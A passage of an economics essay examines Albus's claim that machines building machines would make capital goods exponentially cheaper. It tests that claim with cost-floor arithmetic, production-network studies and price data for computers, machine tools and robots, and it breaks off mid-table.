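# Machines Producing Machines: Falling Equipment Costs and Growth Under AI

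## The claim that machines will make ever cheaper machines

A capital good is a produced good, such as a machine, a robot or a building, that people use to make other goods. A lathe, for example, is a capital good that carpenters use to make chair legs, and it is itself made partly with older machine tools. In the 1970s the American roboticist James Albus argued that if factories could run without workers and make the equipment for further factories, cheaper capital goods would make the next capital goods cheaper still. The cost of manufacturing would then fall exponentially, by roughly the same percentage each year. This claim can be called the "regenerative argument", after a phrase in a 1980 NASA study.

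Albus worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, where he helped develop control systems for robots and an experimental automated factory. He wrote about the economics of automation in a magazine essay, *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (1975), and then in a short book, *Peoples' capitalism* (1976). Much of his interest was in who would own the machines. His plan was to invest public money in profitable industry and pay every citizen an equal dividend, as he later summarised it in *A Computational Theory of Mind*.

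### Albus's four steps

A compact statement of the argument is in *Industrial Robot Technology and Productivity Improvement* (1982), a background paper that Albus wrote for a workshop in July 1981. The host was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, and the paper appeared in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982). The office took no position on its merits. Albus expected fully automated factories perhaps around the turn of the century, and reasoned from there:

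1. Automatic factories make the components of other automatic factories.
2. Each generation of machines produces machines that are cheaper and more sophisticated than itself.
3. The cost of robots and automatic factories therefore falls exponentially, perhaps as fast as the cost of computing.
4. Cheaper equipment lowers the cost of what the factories make, until products cost only slightly more than their raw materials and energy.

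Albus based the exponential fall on an analogy with computing, where costs had dropped by 20 percent a year for 30 years. He attributed this at least partly to the use of computers to design, build and test other computers. A fall of that size compounds to a factor of about 800. In 1981 a robot cost $30,000 to $80,000, and sometimes more, installed and running. If robot costs fell at the same rate as computing costs, a $50,000 robot would cost about $62 after 30 years, less than the cost of the steel in a one-ton machine.

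The exponential fall in cost is in tension with the end point that Albus gave for it. If the products of automatic factories end up costing slightly more than their materials and energy, so will robots, which are also made in those factories, and their cost would then stop falling. The cost that remains after repeated rounds of cheaper machines is the cost floor. If materials and energy make up a tenth of a robot's price and their cost stays the same, a price that falls 20 percent a year would reach the floor in about ten years. The cost of computing had more room to fall because engineers kept fitting more calculation into the same amount of material, but a robot arm that has to lift a car door cannot shrink in that way.

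The floor can also fall, since mines, smelters and power stations use machinery too. *Toward deep automation*, a post in the engineer Eric Drexler's newsletter, gives the example of wind and solar power. Installed equipment accounts for most of their cost, so cheaper capital goods would also lower the price of energy. This argument is harder to apply to ore and land.

Albus did not expect any of this soon. American industry had about 3,000 robots in 1981 and was adding about 1,500 a year. It was forecast to have a million by 2000 at best, too few to affect national productivity. He thought research would have to be ten and perhaps a hundred times larger than everything the country had done so far to significantly affect industrial productivity. He saw no sign of a crash programme, and private investors had reason to hold back because the payoff was distant and a firm might not be able to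 keep its inventions to itself. Even with the research done, he thought, converting American industry would take several decades and many hundreds of billions of dollars, and converting the world's would cost as much as all existing industrial wealth. Perhaps the most important obstacle, he wrote, was that many voters doubted whether they wanted robots on that scale, mainly because they feared losing their jobs.

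The conversion estimate is a little hard to reconcile with the promise of falling prices. If equipment becomes a fifth cheaper every year, a firm that waits three years pays about half. Albus probably expected much of the conversion to happen while people still did most of the work of building robots. Robots were still largely a product of human labour in 1981, and he reckoned that each one installed created two to four person-years of work somewhere in the economy. He thought it would be many years, perhaps many decades, before robots could design, build, install and repair themselves with little human help.

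### NASA's version and the forerunners

A NASA summer study had already used the idea a year before the workshop. Its chapter on a self-reproducing lunar factory, *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), came out of work done between 23 June and 29 August 1980. The chapter's closing part, *Realization*, describes a "regenerative or 'bootstrapping' effect" and credits Albus's 1976 book for the end result, "superautomation". It also includes the computer analogy, but adds a feedback loop through demand. Robots that make robots lower the price of robots, the lower price makes more uses worthwhile, and the added demand brings further automation, which lowers the price again.

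This loop sustains itself only if buyers respond strongly enough to lower prices. If the price of robots falls by 10 percent and sales rise by 20 percent, robot makers take in about 8 percent more money and have both the means and the reason to automate further. If sales rise by only 5 percent, revenue falls by more than 5 percent, and the push to automate weakens with each round. The team did not estimate which case was more likely. Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeated the passage almost word for word in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, but changed "will" to "should" in the claim that using robots to make robots will decrease costs dramatically.

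The idea is much older than robots. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx described how early factories depended on machines that craftsmen built by hand. These machines were expensive, and the number of people skilled enough to build them could grow only gradually. Modern industry therefore had to "construct machines by machines". This became possible once the steam engine supplied strong but controllable power and Henry Maudslay's slide rest replaced the craftsman's hand in holding and guiding a lathe's cutting tool. On cost, Marx concluded that machinery made by machinery loses value relative to its size and effectiveness. He did not claim that this fall repeats at a steady rate in each generation. Twentieth-century engineers came closer to Albus's loop. Freitas and Merkle quote remarks attributed to the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse about a tool factory that could reproduce its own essential parts.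 By this account, the idea met with complete opposition. They also describe a study that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported from 1973 to 1976. The proposed plant would have a crew of ten in place of about 750 workers, and self-reproduction was among the study's goals.

### Three claims in one

Late in life, Albus (2011) still held to the argument in *Path to a Better World*. He cited machine tools that make machine tools, and computers that help make computers, as signs that manufactured goods may one day be as cheap as the products of living organisms. Yet machine tools had been making machine tools since Maudslay's day, and their prices had not fallen nearly as fast as those of computers. The NASA team itself called industrial societies "man-machine replicating systems". An obvious reply is that this replication has always needed people and that automatic factories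 would remove that need. The effect on cost and growth is less obvious, because the regenerative argument conflates a lower cost level, a continuing fall in cost and a multiplying stock of machines.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 to build, of which $40,000 is wages in the builder's own plant. If the builder automates that work at negligible expense, the cost drops to $60,000. Part of that $60,000 pays for the use of other machines. As those become cheaper, the cost falls a little further, depending on how large that part is, and settles at, say, $55,000. The saving is large and permanent, but it happens only once, because the builder cannot eliminate the same wages again.

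The cost of machines keeps falling only if each generation brings a new saving, such as a design with fewer parts or a tool that cuts faster. A factory that makes exact copies of itself from inputs at unchanged prices will keep producing the same machine at the same cost. Albus assumed continued improvement when he wrote that machines would produce machines "more sophisticated than themselves", but he gave no mechanism beyond the computer analogy, and assembling robots does not by itself produce new designs.

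The stock of machines can multiply without machines getting cheaper, just as a herd of cattle can keep doubling although each calf eats as much grass as its mother did. Freitas, who took part in the NASA study, had this kind of growth in mind when he described a lunar factory that builds both production machinery and the machines to make more of it, and so enlarges its capacity "at an increasing rate". More recent writing on AI has moved its emphasis in the same direction. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a future in which robot factories build "more and better robot factories", where "more" means a larger stock and "better" may mean that costs keep falling.

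Some invented figures show how far apart the three can drift:

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost level: price of a machine | $100,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Continuing fall of 20 percent a year: price of a machine | $100,000 | $33,000 | $11,000 | $1,200 |
| Multiplying stock at an unchanged price: number of machines | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

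The multiplying stock in the table grows by about 7 percent a year after allowing for depreciation, the loss of value as capital goods wear out or age. If machines last ten years, a stock of 1,000 needs about 100 new machines a year to stay level and about 170 to grow by 7 percent. Cheaper machines make products cheaper because depreciation is part of a product's cost. In Marx's account, the whole machine takes part in the work but passes its value to the product bit by bit. Leaving interest aside, a $50,000 robot that lasts ten years adds about $5,000 a year to the cost of what it makes, and at half the price it adds $2,500.

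Growth at a constant percentage is exponential. At 7 percent a year, a stock of machines doubles about every ten years, whatever its initial size. The "increasing rate" of Freitas's factory is growth of this kind. Going from 1,000 machines to 2,000 and then to 4,000 adds more machines each decade, but the percentage stays the same. In accelerating growth the percentage itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the number of doublings grows without limit before year 20, so a real economy could follow such a path only for a while. Albus's four steps don't imply acceleration of this kind, which requires further assumptions.

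How much cheap machines can lower the cost of everything else depends on how easily they replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a standard concept in the kind of growth theory that Trammell and Korinek (2023) review in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If robot time becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2 percent more of it per hour of labour, the elasticity is 2, and robots take a growing share of total cost even as they get cheaper. If firms use only half a percent more, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output.

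Albus's own account of arc welding gives an example of complements. A human welder could keep the torch on the work no more than about 30 percent of the time and a robot about 90 percent, so the robot turned out three times as much. But the robots of 1981 could not set up their own work and needed a human assistant. If each robot takes one full-time assistant on a welder's wage, the labour cost of a weld falls to a third of what it was, and even a free robot would not lower it further. Removing that last third requires a robot that can set up its own work, which Albus thought in 1981 was still a long way off.

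## How a saving on one machine passes to the next

In the earlier example of the $100,000 machine, the last $5,000 of the saving came from Albus's loop, in which cheaper machines make other machines cheaper to produce. How much the loop adds to the saving depends mainly on the machine share, the part of a machine's production cost spent on using other machines.

### A single saving and its floor

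Imagine one kind of machine that can help to build more of its own kind. Each new machine takes up half the working life of an older one, and the builder also pays 50 for labour, materials, energy and everything else. The recipe is fixed, so every machine takes the same quantities whatever they cost. If *a* stands for the fraction of an old machine that goes into a new one, then

next cost = *a* × present cost + other costs

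If *a* is 0.5 and a machine now costs 100, the next machine costs 50 + 50 = 100, so the cost does not change.

If the other costs now halve once, from 50 to 25, the next machine costs 75, because its builder still uses equipment that cost 100. The builder after that uses equipment that cost 75, so the machine costs 37.5 + 25 = 62.5. The next two machines cost 56.25 and about 53, and the price approaches 50 without going below it. This cost floor equals the other costs divided by (1 − *a*). Each generation closes half the remaining gap, so most of the saving arrives within three or four generations.

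The loop has doubled the saving, from 25 to 50. But it has only extended the saving to the part of the cost that consists of machines, so the price of the machine ends up falling by half, the same percentage as the other costs.

A given dollar saving does lower the price more when the machine share is large. The machine whose price settled at $55,000 started with a machine share of about 11 percent. At a share of 50 percent, the same $40,000 wage saving would eventually have lowered its price to $20,000.

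Each step in the recursion is one generation of machines, not a fixed number of years. If builders keep their equipment for ten years, the step from 75 to 62.5 could take about a decade. Competition would probably shorten that, because once new machines sell for 75, nobody will pay to use an old one as if it were still worth 100. The cost of using old machines therefore falls before they wear out, and their owners take the loss.

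### When machine builders keep improving

Suppose now that the saving is not a single event and that builders become more productive by *g* percent every year, meaning that they need about *g* percent less of every input to make a machine. This lowers the price of a machine directly. It also lowers the price indirectly, because the machines that builders use get cheaper at the same rate as the machines they sell. Let α be the machine share and *x* the yearly percentage fall in the price of a machine relative to the wage. Then

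*x* = *g* + α*x*, which gives *x* = *g* / (1 − α)

The derivation assumes that the prices of the other inputs keep pace with wages, and that α stays constant. Economists call a production process with constant cost shares "Cobb-Douglas". Its elasticity of substitution is 1, so if machine time becomes 10 percent cheaper, builders increase their use of it just enough to keep its share of their costs the same.

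If *g* is 1 percent, machines become 1.7 percent cheaper a year at a machine share of 0.4, and 5 percent cheaper at a share of 0.8. After 30 years a machine would cost about 60 percent of its original price in the first case and a little over 20 percent in the second, relative to the wage. That is a big difference from the same rate of progress. But if *g* is zero, *x* is zero as well, for any machine share below 1. The loop amplifies continuing progress and does not create it. (At a share of exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and that case, in which labour disappears from production, needs separate treatment.)

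The formula also gives the rate of progress needed for machine costs to fall as Albus's comparison with computers suggests. For machines to become 20 percent cheaper a year relative to wages, machine builders would have to improve by about 13 percent a year if the machine share is 0.4, and by about 4.5 percent a year if it is 0.8.

Actual machine shares seem to be lower than either figure. In *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2026) apply the same kind of price equation to the US economy, adding purchased materials and services as an input. For the producers of buildings, machines and vehicles, they put value added (output minus purchased inputs) at 46 percent of output, and capital's share of value added at 21 percent. Multiplying the two gives a direct machine share of about 10 percent. The suppliers of purchased inputs also use machines,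 and tracing their costs back in the same way raises the total to roughly 29 percent. At that share, 1 percent of progress in making capital goods lowers their price by about 1.4 percent.

This estimate is rough. Gaggl and colleagues count everything that does not go to labour, including profits and land rent, as capital's share, which makes the machine share look larger than it is. But the average also includes construction, which uses a lot of labour and lowers it, so the share for machines alone may be higher.

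The assumption that the machine share stays constant also matters. If productivity doubles in the example with *a* at 0.5, both *a* and the other costs halve. With an otherwise fixed recipe, the price falls from 100 to 33. With Cobb-Douglas costs it would fall to 25, because builders would use more machines as they became cheaper. Under the fixed recipe, the machine share drops to a quarter, so the next 1 percent of progress lowers the price by only 1.3 percent. In general, the amplification fades as machines get cheaper if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, and strengthens if it is above 1 because the machine share rises.

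### Cheaper in terms of what?

So far "cheaper" has meant cheaper relative to the wage, and a machine can become cheaper in that sense even as its dollar price rises. If wages rise by 3 percent a year and machines become 1.7 percent cheaper relative to wages, a machine's dollar price rises by about 1.3 percent a year. A firm deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine would still find the machine a better deal each year.

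Machines may not get cheaper at all relative to other goods. Suppose furniture makers have the same machine share as machine builders, so cheaper machines also lower the price of furniture. If furniture makers make no progress of their own, machines become cheaper relative to furniture at the rate *g*, with no amplification, because both industries benefit equally from the loop. If furniture makers also improve by *g* a year, the relative price doesn't change. A household that gives up a table to invest in machines then gets no more machinery for it than before, even though both take fewer hours of work.

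Albus compared prices with the cost of materials and energy. If the price of steel keeps pace with wages, the formula also correctly gives the fall in a machine's price relative to steel. If cheaper machines make steel cheaper, a machine's price falls faster relative to the wage but more slowly relative to steel. If steel becomes scarce and its price outruns wages, a machine's price falls more slowly relative to the wage but faster relative to steel.

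### Costs that don't fit the recipe

Design and software are the hardest costs to fit into a recipe with fixed quantities per machine, because a firm pays for a design once and can use it for every copy. A $10 million design adds $10,000 to the cost of each machine if the firm sells 1,000, and $100 if it sells 100,000. The cost per machine can therefore fall simply because sales grow. The formula also takes *g* as given, so it leaves out the cost of the research and design that keep *g* above zero.

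"Other costs" include land, ore and energy, but the part of an energy bill that pays for equipment, such as wind turbines, belongs in the machine share. Payments for land and ore stay in "other costs", and they could rise as a growing stock of machines competes for the same sites and deposits, which would raise the cost floor.

Profit margins compound because each machine builder also pays the margin on the machines it uses. If every builder charges 20 percent above cost, the price in the example with *a* at 0.5 and other costs of 50 is 150 instead of 100. A constant margin does not change how fast the price falls, but a rising margin slows the fall. A builder with no competitors may even leave its price unchanged and keep the whole saving, so that none of it passes to the next machine.

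Interest works in a similar way, since a builder has to finance machines for years before they wear out. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a machine worth 100 that loses a tenth of its value a year costs 15 a year to use. If making a new machine takes 3⅓ machines working for a year, machine use costs 50, as in the example. At an interest rate of 10 percent, with the same technology, the price of a machine would rise from 100 to 150.

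When machine prices fall rapidly, using a machine costs more relative to its purchase price. If next year's model will be 20 percent cheaper, the owner of a machine worth 100 loses about 20 in value on top of about 15 in wear and interest, so a year's use costs about 35 instead of 15. Prices can still keep falling at this pace, but the machines of any given year cost more to build than the simple loop suggests.

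### What production networks show

Real machine builders buy castings, motors and electricity from suppliers who have suppliers of their own, and the reasoning behind the formula also applies to this network of industries. The yearly change in an industry's price, relative to the wage, equals the average change in its input prices, weighted by what it spends on each, minus its own productivity growth. Labour counts as an input whose price does not change, since prices are measured relative to the wage.

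McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2021), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, used this relation to test whether prices fall faster in industries with longer supply chains. They measured length by the output multiplier, which equals 1 plus the average multiplier of an industry's inputs, weighted by spending, with labour counting as zero. An industry that pays only for labour has a multiplier of 1. One that spends half its budget on labour and half on its own product has a multiplier of 2, or 1/(1 − α) with α = 0.5.

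The data covered 35 industries in each of 40 countries from 1995 to 2009, or 1,400 industries that together produced about 88 percent of world output. McNerney and colleagues fixed the multipliers at their 1995 values and tracked prices afterwards. Productivity grew by 1.0 percent a year in the average industry, so each additional unit of the multiplier should have made prices fall by a further 1.0 percentage point a year, but the actual figure was 1.6 points.

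The multiplier is a decent guide to average price changes but a poor guide to the price change in any single industry. When industries were sorted by multiplier into groups of about 45, it accounted for 75 percent of the variation in price changes between groups. Across the 1,400 individual industries, it accounted for only 13 percent, according to an earlier version of the study by McNerney and colleagues from 2018. The multiplier does better over longer periods, as good and bad years for productivity average out.

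The 2018 version also has averages for each type of industry, and a few of them show why the scatter is so wide. The fourth column of the table below is the difference between the price change and the industry's own contribution.

| Industry | Output multiplier | Own productivity growth, % a year | Price change through inputs, % a year | Total price change relative to the wage, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
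| Electrical and optical equipment | 3.55 | 2.66 | −3.00 | −5.66 |
| Machinery | 3.37 | 1.87 | −1.97 | −3.84 |
| Construction | 3.19 | −0.48 | −1.71 | −1.23 |
| Refined petroleum and nuclear fuel | 3.66 | −1.05 | −0.73 | +0.32 |
| Health and social work | 2.29 | −0.59 | −1.10 | −0.51 |

Machinery prices fell 3.8 percent a year, close to the roughly 3.4 percent that the industry's multiplier implies. About half of that fall came through cheaper inputs. The rate is far below the 20 percent a year that Albus had in mind. Construction has almost the same multiplier, but its price fell only a third as fast because productivity in construction itself declined, and long supply chains did not make up for that.

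Across all 1,400 industries, cheaper inputs lowered prices by an average of 1.65 percent a year, and the industries' own progress lowered them by another 1.06 percent. Cheaper inputs contributed more than the industries' own progress in 64 percent of industries. McNerney and colleagues calculated each industry's progress as whatever part of its price change the inputs did not explain, so the split is bookkeeping rather than a test. A cut in profit margins, for example, would count as progress.

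A stricter test in the 2018 version used productivity data from the first ten years to forecast price changes in the last four. The forecasts correlated clearly with the actual changes, but prices fell faster than predicted. This discrepancy almost disappeared once the forecast included the tendency of industries with long supply chains to have faster productivity growth of their own. This tendency also explains why the slope in the main test was 1.6 and not 1.0. The model does not account for this tendency because it takes productivity growth as given.

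Countries show a similar pattern. Those with longer production chains in 1995 tended to have faster growth in output per hour over the next 14 years, with a correlation of 0.53. It is hard to know how much of this growth the chains caused. A country that is catching up, such as China, may have both long chains and rapid growth because it invests heavily, and McNerney and colleagues accept that investment could drive both.

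For the regenerative argument, the main limitation of the test is that it didn't count machines as inputs. In the data, a purchase of new equipment counts as final demand, like a household's purchase of a car, and only things that firms use up in production, such as steel, components and electricity, count as inputs. The results therefore support the arithmetic of passing on savings, but they don't show how strongly a fall in machine prices lowers the cost of making more machines.

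*Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) does include that loop. In its model of the US economy, industries use each other's capital goods and materials. The effect of an industry's progress on long-run growth can then be up to three times the industry's share of the economy, and durable goods and construction are among the industries with the largest effects. But for most of the period they studied, the loop amplified a slowdown. US trend growth fell by nearly 3 percentage points between 1950 and 2018. Construction alone lowered trend growth by about 1 point between 1950 and 1980, and durable goods lowered it by almost 2 points between 2000 and 2018. They found no industry that steadily raised the growth rate over those 70 years.

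More recent work by Gaggl and colleagues separates the network that makes capital goods from the network that makes materials and services for current use. They estimate that productivity growth among the makers of capital goods accounted for 43 percent of US growth in output per worker from 1960 to 1980 and 94 percent since 2000. The share rose partly because overall growth was slower after 2000 and the contribution of current inputs turned negative. Still, McNerney and colleagues tested only the supply chains for current inputs, which by this estimate have recently added little to US growth, and left out those for capital goods, which have accounted for most of it.

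Gaggl and colleagues trace part of the difference to substitution. Firms that invest can switch fairly easily between physical equipment and products such as software, so their spending moves towards whatever is improving fastest. The researchers estimate that this shift alone produced about a fifth of growth since 2000. But they find that goods and services are complements when used as current inputs, and a growing share of that spending goes to the suppliers that improve most slowly.

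The word "chain" is a simplification. *Product-level value chains from firm data* (Fessina, Tacchella and Zaccaria, 2025) used the imports and exports of Italian firms to map which of about 5,000 products go into which others. On a scale where 1 means a perfect order from basic goods to final ones, the network scored 0.15. That is more order than chance would produce, but the order disappeared when the products were grouped into broad categories. One reason is that even basic goods such as textile fibres take machinery to produce. The regenerative argument depends on this circularity, which data on 35 broad industries can capture only crudely.

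Learning from suppliers may also help explain why industries with long supply chains improve faster themselves. In *Interdependent Total Factor Productivity in an Input-Output model*, Bombarde and Krause (2023) built a model in which an industry learns from its suppliers' progress, so better suppliers raise its productivity as well as lower its costs. The loop is then stronger than price data on a single industry would suggest, but an industry that lags behind also slows down everyone who buys from it. Bombarde and Krause did not test the model against data. Even in the model, the loop does not sustain itself, because the steady rate of progress drops to zero unless research effort keeps growing.

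## What has happened to the prices of machines, robots and computers

Albus forecast that robots would become about 20 percent cheaper every year, as computers had. More than four decades of price data are now available to test that forecast. The data also provide less direct evidence on whether computers became cheaper because computers were used to make them. Computers kept getting cheaper at close to the old rate, but machine tools and most other factory machinery hardly became cheaper relative to consumer goods.

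### What counts as a cheaper machine

A price index has to separate changes in price from changes in the product. Cummins and Violante (2002), in *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)*, give the example of a new computer that costs the same as a new one did five years ago but has ten times the computing power. Its price has in effect fallen by nine tenths. Statisticians can make this quality adjustment by following the price of an identical model from year to year. They can also estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, and subtract the value of any improvement.

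Improvements in a lathe or a crane are harder to price. The economist Robert Gordon used prices and specifications from mail-order catalogues, magazines and other sources to build quality-adjusted indexes for 22 kinds of equipment from 1947 to 1983. He found that official indexes had missed much of the improvement. Cummins and Violante extended his work to 2000 by assuming that official figures for most equipment other than computers and software kept missing improvements in the same way. They estimate that official figures overstated annual price growth for equipment and software as a whole by about 2.5 percentage points.

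That assumption is open to doubt, because official statisticians kept refining their methods. Gourio and Rognlie (2020), in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices*, use the newer official prices and say it is unclear whether the remaining errors are larger for equipment than for consumer goods. Some oddities remained in 2000. The official price of software that firms write for themselves depended on programmers' pay and the cost of their supplies, so a programmer who became twice as productive did not make the software cheaper in the statistics. By this measure, such software improved by only 0.2 percent a year between 1960 and 2000, compared with 15 percent for packaged software.

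Equipment prices also have to be adjusted for inflation, which economists usually do by dividing them by the price of consumer goods and services. *The new view of growth and business cycles*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the example of a bicycle-making machine that cost fewer restaurant meals in 1998 than in 1958. Wages tend to rise faster than consumer prices, so the price of a machine usually falls faster relative to wages than relative to consumer prices.

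The progress behind this falling relative price is called "investment-specific technical change". Suppose people can give up one unit of consumer goods to get *q* units of equipment. Competition then pushes the price of a unit of equipment to 1/*q* units of consumer goods, so a 3 percent fall in the price means *q* has risen by about 3 percent.

### From cheaper equipment to growth

Gordon's figures show that the fall was large. *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* (Hornstein and Krusell) puts it at more than 3 percent a year for new equipment and consumer durables, and *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001) puts it at 4 percent a year for equipment over the postwar period. In the best-known estimate of the effect on growth, *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) attributes 58 percent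 of US productivity growth between 1954 and 1990 to investment-specific technical change.

Their method separates it from neutral progress, which lets the same workers and machines produce more of everything. Investment-specific progress raises output only when firms buy the new equipment. The relative price of equipment gives its pace, and neutral progress is whatever growth remains unexplained. For an economy on a steady path, Gourio and Rognlie write the relation in a form that amounts to

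growth in output per worker = (*n* + *k* × *f*) / (1 − *k*)

Here *n* is neutral progress, *k* is capital's share of income and *f* is the yearly percentage fall in the relative price of capital goods. Dividing by 1 − *k* accounts for reinvestment, since some of the extra output is invested in more capital, which raises output again. With a capital share of about a third and prices falling by 1 percent a year, cheaper capital goods add about half a percentage point to growth.

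Better equipment explains much more of growth when reinvestment is counted. In a simple tally of inputs, Cummins and Violante find that it accounts for about 20 percent of US growth after the war. When they also include the extra capital people accumulated because equipment was improving, it accounts for 60 percent of growth in output per worker. Better-educated and more experienced workers account for another 25 percent, and neutral technological progress for the remaining 15 percent.

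Gourio and Rognlie estimate a much smaller contribution from cheaper capital goods, mainly because they average prices differently. The usual index weights each type of capital by what firms spend on it in a year. Firms replace computers every few years, so computers made up 3.5 percent of investment spending between 1970 and 2017 but only 0.5 percent of the capital stock. For growth, the right weight is the cost of using each type of capital for a year, including interest and loss of value. With these weights, capital goods became cheaper by 0.4 percent a year instead of 1.0 percent, and the contribution drops from 44 percent of growth in output per hour to 17 percent.

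The gap between 58 percent and 17 percent also reflects different periods and the steeper price falls in Gordon's data. Greenwood and colleagues had already avoided part of the weighting problem by treating equipment and structures separately. Gourio and Rognlie's own figure rises to 42 percent for 2006 to 2017, but only because growth was so weak. The contribution itself fell to 0.29 percentage points a year, from 0.37 in the previous two decades.

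Gaggl and colleagues give a much higher estimate, crediting the makers of capital goods with 94 percent of growth since 2000. But their estimate includes all productivity growth in those industries, while a relative price reflects only how much faster productivity grew there than among the makers of consumer goods.

Productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973, even though equipment kept improving. If better equipment explains more of the growth in those years, neutral progress has to explain less, and in Cummins and Violante's simple tally neutral progress turns slightly negative in the 1980s and 1990s. Greenwood and Jovanovic suggest that firms needed years to learn to use the new information technology. They cite an estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on putting new technologies into use as on inventing them. If so, a fall in machine prices can take a long time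 to raise output.

### Computers and everything else

Only a few products became much cheaper, which the averages don't show. The table shows how much faster (+) or slower (−) the price of each type of capital good rose than consumer prices, in percentage points a year. For single types of equipment, the figures in the first column are the price changes in Gourio and Rognlie's appendix minus consumer price inflation of about 3.9 percent a year.

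| Type of capital good | Official prices, 1970–2017 (Gourio and Rognlie) | Larger quality adjustment, 1948–2000 (Cummins and Violante) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | −16 | −23.5 (from 1960) |
| Communication equipment | −6 | −8.7 |
| Metalworking machinery | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| General industrial equipment | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Special industry machinery | +0.1 | −3.8 |
| Nonresidential structures | +1.0 | slightly above 0 |

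Relative to consumer goods, computers became about 3,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 2017. Albus's rate of 20 percent a year would have made them about 36,000 times cheaper, so it was somewhat too high, but he was right that prices would keep falling for decades. Metalworking machinery, the category that includes machine tools, became about 10 percent cheaper over the same period.

Among the three types of factory machinery, the columns differ most for special industry machinery, which is hard to compare from year to year because firms build it for particular trades. They differ much less for metalworking machinery, where Cummins and Violante found no statistically significant sign that official prices had missed quality improvements. Better measurement would therefore probably not show machine tool prices falling the way computer prices have.

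Computers alone account for more than half of the fall in the usual index of investment prices. Without computers, communication equipment and software, the index would not have fallen at all. The price of buildings, which make up about three quarters of the private capital stock, has risen. Part of that rise may be a failure to measure improvements in buildings. Gort, Greenwood and Rupert (1999), in *How much of economic growth is fueled by investment-specific technological progress?*, attribute more than half of US growth to advances in equipment and structures together. According to Cummins and Violante, the three put progress in structures at about 1 percent a year, which would roughly cancel the official price rise but not make buildings cheaper.

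More recent official figures look similar. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity*, the index for manufacturing industries' capital equipment was 252 in December 2025, compared with 100 in 1982. Consumer prices a little more than tripled, so this equipment became roughly a fifth cheaper relative to consumer goods over 43 years, a fall that would have taken one year at the rate Albus had in mind.

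The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Equipment*, which covers all kinds of equipment, including computers, rose by 13 percent between 2017 and 2024. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so equipment became some 10 percent cheaper relative to consumer prices, or a little over 1 percent a year. The St. Louis Fed's *Relative Price of Equipment* fell by 30 percent over nearly the same period. If both series used the same equipment prices, consumer prices would have had to rise by more than 60 percent to produce that fall. The St. Louis series therefore probably includes a larger quality adjustment, similar to Gordon's, and is subject to the same doubts about whether old corrections still apply.

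Industrial equipment, which includes most factory machinery, has recently become more expensive. Its price in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product, chained price index* was 31 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in 2017, about the same increase as in consumer prices. It rose at annual rates of 4.5 to 8.6 percent in the last three quarters of 2025, and new American tariffs that year may explain part of this rise. According to the Bureau's *Gross Private Domestic Investment*, the price then levelled off and fell slightly in the first half of 2026.

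### Robots

A robot cost $30,000 to $80,000 in 1981, according to Albus's paper for the Office of Technology Assessment. If its price had fallen 20 percent a year, a $50,000 robot would have cost less than $3 by 2025, but industrial robots still typically cost tens of thousands of dollars.

This comparison understates how much cheaper robots have become, for two reasons. Prices in general have more than tripled, so $50,000 in 1981 corresponds to more than $150,000 today. Today's robots are also better than those of 1981, few of which could see what they were handling. But these corrections are too small to close the gap. A robot that still sells for $50,000 would have to do more than 5,000 times as much work as the 1981 model to have become 20 percent cheaper a year relative to consumer goods. Computers can improve that much, but a welding robot can't if it already keeps its torch on the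 work 90 percent of the time.

A more plausible guess is that a robot at the same dollar price now does three times as much useful work. Combined with inflation, that would make robot work about ten times cheaper relative to consumer goods over 44 years, or about 5 percent cheaper a year. Its relative price would have fallen much faster than that of machine tools and much more slowly than that of computers. This guess can't be checked against the official data that Gourio and Rognlie use, because their two dozen types of equipment do not include robots as a separate category.

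Albus's prices were for a robot "installed and operating", and much of the installation work happens at the customer's plant, where someone has to fit the robot to its tools and the parts it will handle, then program it. Albus noted that programming a weld typically took much longer than making it, so robots paid off only when they repeated the same weld many times. If the arm accounts for half the cost of an installed system, even a free arm would lower that cost only by half. Software that lets a robot locate parts and plan its own movements could save more. Albus expected software costs to be the main obstacle to better robots for the foreseeable future, even as computing hardware kept getting cheaper.

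Cheap electronics have had a limited effect for a similar reason. Suppose the controller makes up 20 percent of a robot's cost and becomes 16 percent cheaper a year, while the costs of motors, gears, castings and assembly keep pace with consumer prices. After ten years the robot is about 16 percent cheaper in real terms. Even a free controller would reduce the robot's original cost by only 20 percent, so little further saving is possible.

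Albus's forecast of robot prices was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, even if robots now do three times as much work. But he expected the exponential fall to begin only once automatic factories made each other's parts, and industry never reached that point on the scale he imagined. The price record therefore does not show what would happen if it did. It is better evidence about the analogy behind his forecast, that products rapidly become cheaper when they help to make more of their own kind.

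### Does self-use explain the difference?

Machine tools are the obvious test of that analogy because they have long made parts for other machine tools. They rank near the bottom of the list of products by how fast they became cheaper, so a product's use in its own production is not enough to make its price fall rapidly.

One reason is that machines account for only a modest part of what machines cost. Jerome (1934), in *Characteristics of the Machine-Producing Industries*, estimated where the money went when a user paid $1,000 for a typical machine in 1925:

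| Part of the price | Amount | Of which wages and salaries, including those paid by suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | $320 | $233 |
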